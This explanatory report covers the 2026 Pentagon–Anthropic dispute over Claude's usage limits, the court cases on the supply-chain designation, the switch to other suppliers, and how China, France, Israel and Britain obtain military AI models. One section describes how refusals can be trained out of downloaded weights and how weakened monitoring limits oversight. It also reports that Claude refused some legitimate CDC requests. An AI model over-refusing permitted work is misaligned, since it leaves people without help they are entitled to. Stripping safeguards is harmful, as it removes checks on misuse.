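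Hegseth allowed six months to switch from Anthropic to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the tools used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The Marine Corps, which had less to replace, would adopt Maven without Claude, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (2026) in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*.

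Smaller companies saw an opportunity in April, when generals and investors were suddenly calling defense AI start-ups (Stone, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). But the Pentagon chose mostly large suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (PYMNTS, *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks*, 2026), and it soon added Oracle. The companies accepted "any lawful use" of their technology, the standard Anthropic had resisted.

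Most of the eight companies in the Defense Department's expanded classified AI work do not build frontier models. AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were offering models that competed directly with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing. Nvidia makes chips and the open-weight Nemotron models, and Reflection is a young company that develops open-weight models.

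In June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the switch from Claude was about 90 percent complete and that all the Maven work had switched "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month.

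The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The original target was the end of August, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, so the move took a little over seven months instead of six. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nemotron, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

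Other people described a harder transition. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, and a former defense official said removing such a deeply embedded tool would be painful. This may be consistent with Michael's account, since Maven may have switched first while other systems kept Claude. But both Michael and Sankar had reasons to make the change look easy. Michael had defended the break with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the ability to swap one model for another. No public test compares the military's work before and after the switch.

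### What dependence on a few suppliers costs

Software written for one model doesn't always work well with another. To replace a model, engineers have to remove the old one from each system separately, and the new one needs its own security approvals. A specialist interviewed by Scientific American called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Analysts who have used Claude for months know which mistakes it tends to make. If they switch to GPT or Grok, possibly during a war, they have to learn the new model's mistakes.

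Michael called relying on one supplier a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. He also told CNBC in May that it would have been irresponsible, according to The Commercial Dispatch. He said soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

The Pentagon keeps several models available and lets the people who build applications choose among them, so that if one supplier withdraws or is excluded, work can move to another model that is already approved. Open-weight models give further protection because the Pentagon can keep a copy of the weights and run the model without its developer. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the American ones are weaker than the leading commercial models, so for the hardest tasks the American ones would be only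 an emergency substitute.

Using several suppliers takes more work than using one, because someone has to approve, test and update every model. The Pentagon cut the staff of its independent testing office by half in 2025. If officials test four models only thinly, users will have little basis for choosing among them.

Having a choice of models also does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on the company that integrates them. Palantir could replace Claude inside Maven because its software connects the models to the military's data and users. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have to rebuild those connections, which would probably be harder than replacing a model.

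## The dispute over what a purchased model may be used for

The Pentagon replaced Claude because Anthropic would not let it use the model for every lawful purpose. The company had already accepted nearly all military uses, but it refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was mainly about whether the buyer or the seller decides how the model may be used.

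### The limits Anthropic kept

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies on systems approved for data classified up to Secret. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed and draws on emails the two sides exchanged.

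Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 their policy allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have regarded these limits as a danger at the time. A department security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company received one of the four $200 million agreements.

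In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then traded emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March.

### From the January order to the designation

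On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In an AI strategy memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract to buy AI services. The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

A US raid in Venezuela on 3 January, which captured President Nicolás Maduro, added to the distrust. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the part its own technology played in the raid. Michael later cited this as a reason to worry that the company might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of its tools.

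When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

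Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X, and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and supply most of Anthropic's computing, so enforcing that sentence literally would have cut the company off from most of its chips.

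Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the risk afterward, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, though Michael emailed Amodei that morning about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

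### The department's argument

The department argues that a supplier should have no say in a lawful operation. Officers answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, while a company's executives answer to its owners. Someone also has to interpret Anthropic's two limits, deciding how much data makes surveillance "mass", or whether a weapon is fully autonomous when an officer approves a plan and software then picks among the targets. An officer cannot wait for a company's lawyers to settle such questions during an attack.

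Michael said in a court declaration that this was a real prospect. At a meeting on 4 December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders stated that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Judge Lin found nothing else in the record to suggest that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, and the company may have meant the offer as a concession. But a military official would understandably dislike having to make that call.

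The department also says the law already covers both subjects. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force. If so, Anthropic's terms either add nothing or prohibit something Congress and the president allow.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. Thayer objects to a "mission-critical" supplier taking the business and reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do with the product. This argument is serious because Claude was part of Maven during the war in Iran, so a disagreement over a contract term could have affected operations there.

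### The company's argument

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the proposals came from knowledge of how these models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was not permanent, and it did not object to the use of Claude in planning strikes that people approve.

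It argued that surveillance law was written for a time when watching people took a lot of labor. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needed two hours to assemble such records into a file on one person. Files on all roughly 270 million American adults would take 540 million hours, or a year's work for 270,000 analysts, so no agency could do it. A model could assemble them in a small fraction of the time, without any new law.

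"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the department writes some of the rules itself. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general. Directive 3000.09, which covers them, is department policy, and a defense secretary can revise or replace it without Congress's approval.

The reliability argument, though, supports a warning or a requirement to test the model first about as well as it supports a ban. The Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons and takes responsibility for them, but that reply is less convincing now that it has halved its testing office. The surveillance argument is a case for legislation. Anthropic was trying to get by contract a protection that Congress had not provided. That is awkward in a democracy, but a seller is normally free to propose terms and a buyer to reject them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another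 supplier if it rejected Anthropic's terms.

### Critics who accept cancellation but not the designation

Many of Anthropic's defenders think the Pentagon was entitled to take that offer. Judge Lin, who ruled for the company, called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, accepted that the government could cancel the contract but opposed the designation. The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, also distinguishes winding down a relationship through ordinary procurement from using a rarely invoked security law.

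A company loses one customer when a contract is canceled, but Anthropic said the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that outsiders filed 15 briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the case in the appeals court and one, by Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who took the unusual step of asking a court to help a competitor.

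The feared collapse did not happen, and Anthropic's revenue grew several times over in 2026, partly because a court suspended the broadest measures within a month. A smaller company with more of its sales in defense might not have survived until the court acted.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two supply chain laws at once, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
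|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August | Court upheld the exclusion, 25 September |

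Congress passed the 2010 law because it worried that equipment from global suppliers would leave military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers more kinds of conduct. A company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

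Neither law lets the secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. The Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's post on this point in the California case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system unless the department separately told them not to.

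The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures in the California case, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war.

### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The most important was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speech.

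A company making such a claim has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had written of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had stated in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

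The government replied that it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, but Lin was not persuaded. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which officials praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed using its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

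By then, the government's technical case had largely failed. Michael's memo had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic altering Claude during an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

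Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, that the 2010 law did not cover an openly stated usage restriction, and that the decision was arbitrary. The record did not show that anyone had considered a milder measure, though the law requires the secretary to find that none is reasonably available. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

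The retaliation finding is the most open to dispute. Anthropic rejected the contract term and criticized the department in the same statement on 26 February, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to either.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit chose the other explanation and upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account with quotations.

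The 2018 law covers the risk that a person will "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function or use. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how broadly the majority defined both words. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company does what the law describes if it trains a model not to do certain things and refuses to let a customer use it for them. The majority assumed Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

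Anthropic objected that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of any model, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version in training. Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, when he told the company's lawyer that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

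This answer is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot change installed models, because Lin was describing the copy the Pentagon already has, while Katsas was describing the next version it will want. But third-party cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new version before approving it, and the government never explained in the California case why those tests would miss a hidden restriction.

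The majority also held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor and could make "a clean break". It found that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth turned down its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for what it had said.

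### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. Her dissent focuses on the word "manipulate". Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the more specific words before it. Here the list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson took "manipulate" to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that writes its restrictions into a contract and enforces them openly does not fit that definition, because it deceives no one.

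Henderson also said that, under the ruling, any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law used "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's definitions would cover much ordinary business. A software company that disables a feature when a customer stops paying also controls its product and declines to allow a use. The secretary would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary for national security. The practical limit is therefore how closely courts examine that finding, and this court deferred to it.

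The ruling also doesn't fit the facts about AI well. OpenAI and Google train new versions of their models too, and could build restrictions into them. Anthropic differed in telling the Pentagon about its restrictions in advance, which a saboteur would not do. Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a supply chain security law.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes, but they conflict on the government's motive.

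### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

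The petition was still pending in the second half of November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The losing side could then go to the Supreme Court. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

A victory for Anthropic would not return Claude to the Pentagon, which had finished removing the company's products by early October. No court has suggested that the Pentagon must buy them again. But the outcome will affect how hard other suppliers can bargain.

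### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on the evening of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, and published parts of the contract the next day. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but bars the department from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

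That limit depends on the government's own rules. If the department stopped requiring human control over some weapon, the clause on its face would no longer cover that weapon. OpenAI argued that the contract protects against this because it names the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance in early March. It rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also said its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a further agreement to use the models. As written, this comes close to one of the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon could not accept any such term. But the word "intentional" is open to dispute, and the clause refers back to existing law.

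In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had described "safety theater". His company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, but his criticism raised a fair question about what the terms would do in practice.

The disputed version of OpenAI's contract that The Intercept obtained added to the doubts. It called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that turn down as few military requests as possible. OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the Pentagon agreed to delete it. The Intercept points out that it had asked only for final documents, that none of those it received is labelled a draft, and that both sides signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to a version with the same number. The government has not released a different final text. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the draft is good evidence of what the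 Pentagon wanted.

Google accepted "any lawful purpose" in its spring 2026 agreement. According to press reports, the agreement also states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The statement of intended use is weaker than a prohibition, and the lack of a veto weakens it further.

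xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. It made no public objection, and no additional limits in its contract are publicly known.

### How a company can enforce a limit

Suppose an analyst on a Secret network asks a model to build files on 50,000 Americans from phone location data the government has bought, and the developer's contract forbids this.

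The contract can't stop the analyst. If Anthropic had learned of such a request, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin described the company's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that it had no technical means to enforce. Contractor employees who knew about the files could not legally tell anyone who lacked a clearance. The department would mostly be policing itself, though the contract still has some value because government lawyers read contracts and an official who objects to an order can point to one.

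A model trained to refuse certain requests still tends to refuse them on a classified network, without a connection to the developer, because its weights don't change once it is installed. But the model has only what the analyst types. The prompt may not show that the phone numbers belong to Americans, and the analyst could ask about one person at a time. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A demand for "minimal refusal rates" directly targets this kind of safeguard.

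Monitoring software could detect the pattern across thousands of requests. But Claude Gov has only a reduced form of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its commercial models. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. OpenAI said it would run its own safety software for the Pentagon in the cloud, which could preserve more of the monitoring, provided the Pentagon lets OpenAI's cleared staff see the results and act on them.

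The remaining possibility is that an OpenAI engineer working inside the military sees the analyst's files and objects. The engineer could report it to a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of Congress, but could not discuss the details with colleagues who lack clearances. Engineers whose job is to make the system useful to a headquarters may also be reluctant to accuse the people they work with. The contract's oversight section is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell what authority these engineers have.

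Of the safeguards, trained refusals survive best on a classified network, although they are crude. Monitoring and staff help only as far as the customer permits. Anthropic had even less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than either side's public statements implied. Its main remaining power was to decide how to train the next version and whether to supply it, and the D.C. Circuit counted that power as part of the risk.

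## How other countries' militaries obtain frontier models

The Pentagon replaced Claude mostly with models from other American companies. No other country has several frontier labs to choose from, so other militaries have to accept an older model, a weaker domestic supplier or dependence on the United States. China's military adapts models that Chinese companies have released openly. France has an agreement with its leading AI company, Israel's military intelligence has reportedly trained its own model, and Britain buys from American companies.

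### China's released models and civilian contractors

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) relies on models from Chinese companies because, as far as outsiders know, the state has not built any as good. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years and found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech technology firm iFlytek.

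In March 2025, a Chinese military unit in Anhui province asked for a hacker training ground that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests involved controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles and producing propaganda.

The units that made these requests may not have received the models. Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but its evidence was a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. Counts of the requests vary. Reuters, in a report in the Taipei Times (2025), described a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*,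 found dozens of requests for DeepSeek within six months. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement site posts every day, though secret purchases would not appear there.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 award notices for the PLA's AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, covering 1,560 winners. Of these, 338 won at least two contracts, and nearly three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership. Such firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies and defense-linked institutes made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. Some universities without well-documented ties to the defense sector also won work with clear military uses.

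Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues also counted self-driving vehicles, virtual reality and factory robots as AI-related, so their figures can't show how much the PLA spends on language models. Their data lacked classified contracts and some notices from early 2023, and they had to rely on firms' own disclosures about ownership.

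Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the contracts involving DeepSeek. These firms act as integrators. One of the largest, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers based mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, which the United States cannot cut off. But the PLA also wants American hardware. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

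Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise it for needing less computing power. Experts at an army artillery academy think the R1 model is too large for small drones and report that the V3 model sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defense institutes also found that response times fluctuated and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

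### What released weights change

A PLA contractor can download DeepSeek's weights, copy them to a military network and train the model further on military data without DeepSeek's involvement. This training can also remove the model's refusals. DeepSeek receives no prompts from the military users and cannot switch the model off. Only the PLA, the contractor and their supervisors can see how the model is used.

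A developer's usage policy is very hard to enforce under these conditions. The original license for DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under a license that allows almost any use. The change probably made little difference to the PLA, since DeepSeek was unlikely to sue its own country's military.

American developers have the same problem. One of the models the PLA laboratory wanted to run on its H100 chips was "DeepSeek-70B". This was most likely a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers, because that is DeepSeek's best-known model of that size. To enforce its ban on military use, Meta would have to find out what a closed PLA laboratory was running and then persuade a Chinese court to act.

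Militaries gain this independence by accepting an older model. A downloaded copy does not improve by itself, and its developer may not release the next version. The Chinese models already lag by some months, and a military often has to use a smaller one. R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, holding them would take at least nine H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model that the laboratory also asked for fits on one chip, but it is less capable.

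McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting China's access to American chips would also slow its military, because the PLA uses models that Chinese companies trained on them. This is plausible for future models, but the limits would not affect the models the PLA already has. The PLA could also download open-weight models from other countries if Chinese labs fell behind. As McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, public notices cannot establish how widely the PLA has adopted any of these systems.

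### France and Mistral

France has a domestic supplier in Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models. In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that AMIAD, its agency for defense AI, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement, which AMIAD oversees, covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service.

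Mistral said its models would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would train them further for defense, Marchandon reported for Reuters. AMIAD has a classified supercomputer, Asgard, for such work. If the weights are on French machines, Mistral can't switch the models off remotely, and French officials decide who may see the prompts. Mistral could still refuse to supply new versions or renew the agreement. France also depends on American hardware, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Asgard with the French telecom company Orange. But a US export ban would affect replacement parts and later machines more than Asgard, which is already running.

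More is known about the models' purposes than about their results. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit.

France also sought European funding for Arcadia, a command-and-control system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, but failed to get any. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project seemed too typically French, while the shortlisted bids included around ten manufacturers from several countries. It is hard to persuade neighboring countries to fund a system that one country controls completely.

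The bigger drawback of the French approach is that Mistral trails both the American and the Chinese leaders in capability, probably by more than the few months that separate those two. The gap may not matter much for drafting a contract, but it would matter for finding flaws in an enemy's software. France is also trying to make suppliers easier to replace. Its arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that it can add AI from start-ups and from AMIAD to other companies' systems, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

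If Mistral refused a military use, its legal position would differ from Anthropic's. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, points out that the EU AI Act exempts military uses, so a European lab would have to rely on its contract. It would have no American-style designation to challenge in court and no AI regulator to appeal to. This comparison leaves out European governments' own procurement and emergency laws, and no public dispute has yet tested how those would apply to an AI lab.

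### Israel's in-house model

Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, is the best-documented case of a military training its own large language model. A joint investigation published in March 2025 by the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine found that the unit was training a model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The model was still under development at the time, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

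The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors. Commercial models had been trained mainly on written text from the internet, while the phone calls and messages the unit collected were largely in spoken Palestinian and Lebanese dialects. Reservists with experience at Google, Meta and Microsoft worked on the model, according to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025), so even this in-house model drew on skills learned at commercial labs. A former military technologist who said he had overseen the project had already described part of it in a public talk (Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*).

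It is not publicly established whether the unit started from random weights or from an existing model. Either would have been cheap. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare*, a secondary account, puts the training text at about 100 billion words. That is around 130 billion tokens at the usual rate for English, though Arabic may need more. By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, this would suit a model with 6.5 billion weights, and the training run would take

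6 × 6.5 × 10^9 × 1.3 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^21 operations.

That is about a sixtieth of the computing used to train GPT-3. H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could do it for about $7,000, at $2 per chip per hour. Training an existing model with 70 billion weights on the same text would cost about $76,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed attempts or transcribing the calls, but computing was clearly not the obstacle, and the unit had data that no company could get.

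A model this small would be far behind the frontier at most tasks, but it might still be better than GPT or Claude at following a phone call in a Palestinian dialect. No outside developer can switch it off or see what officers ask it, so no outsider can check it for mistakes that could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

The unit did depend on a foreign company for storage. It kept a huge archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and leaked files suggested that much of its sensitive data was in the Netherlands and Ireland, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. In September 2025, after press reports about the archive, Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records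 and had not read the customer's data. It could enforce its terms because the customer was using its computers. DeepSeek and Meta can't count on having that control once someone has downloaded their weights.

### Britain's American suppliers

The Ministry of Defence's largest known agreement of this kind is a £400 million contract with Google, announced in September 2025, for an "air-gapped" cloud, meaning one with no connection to outside networks (Google Cloud, 2025). Google promised access to its "advanced AI and machine learning tools" without naming a model, but it sells Gemini for this type of system. Palantir, the American integrator, also has a contract with the ministry worth about £240 million.

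The ministry chose a wider group for targeting and decision support. Computer Weekly reports that a January award notice lists 26 firms for the next four years, including the American companies Anduril and Oracle and the German company Helsing. These firms mostly build military systems rather than frontier models.

The air-gapped cloud keeps Britain's data in the country under the ministry's control, and Google should not be able to read prompts or switch off a model from California. But Google plans to hire a team in Britain to manage the technology, and the ministry will need the company for repairs and new models. Of the four countries' arrangements, this one can bring a military closest to the frontier, after a delay for security approval, but only while Google and the US government are willing to supply the next version.

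That willingness can change quickly, even toward a close ally, as Britain learned in June 2026. The US order against foreign access took Anthropic's two newest models offline for all users, including those in Britain, until 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. Keir Starmer's government asked the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Later in June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. No public evidence shows that British forces relied on any of these models.

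Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend running frontier models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They consider it impossible for Britain to build its own frontier models. Running a model locally requires its weights, and the leading American labs do not let customers download those of their best models. Britain would therefore have to negotiate for isolated copies, as it has with Google, or use weaker open-weight models.

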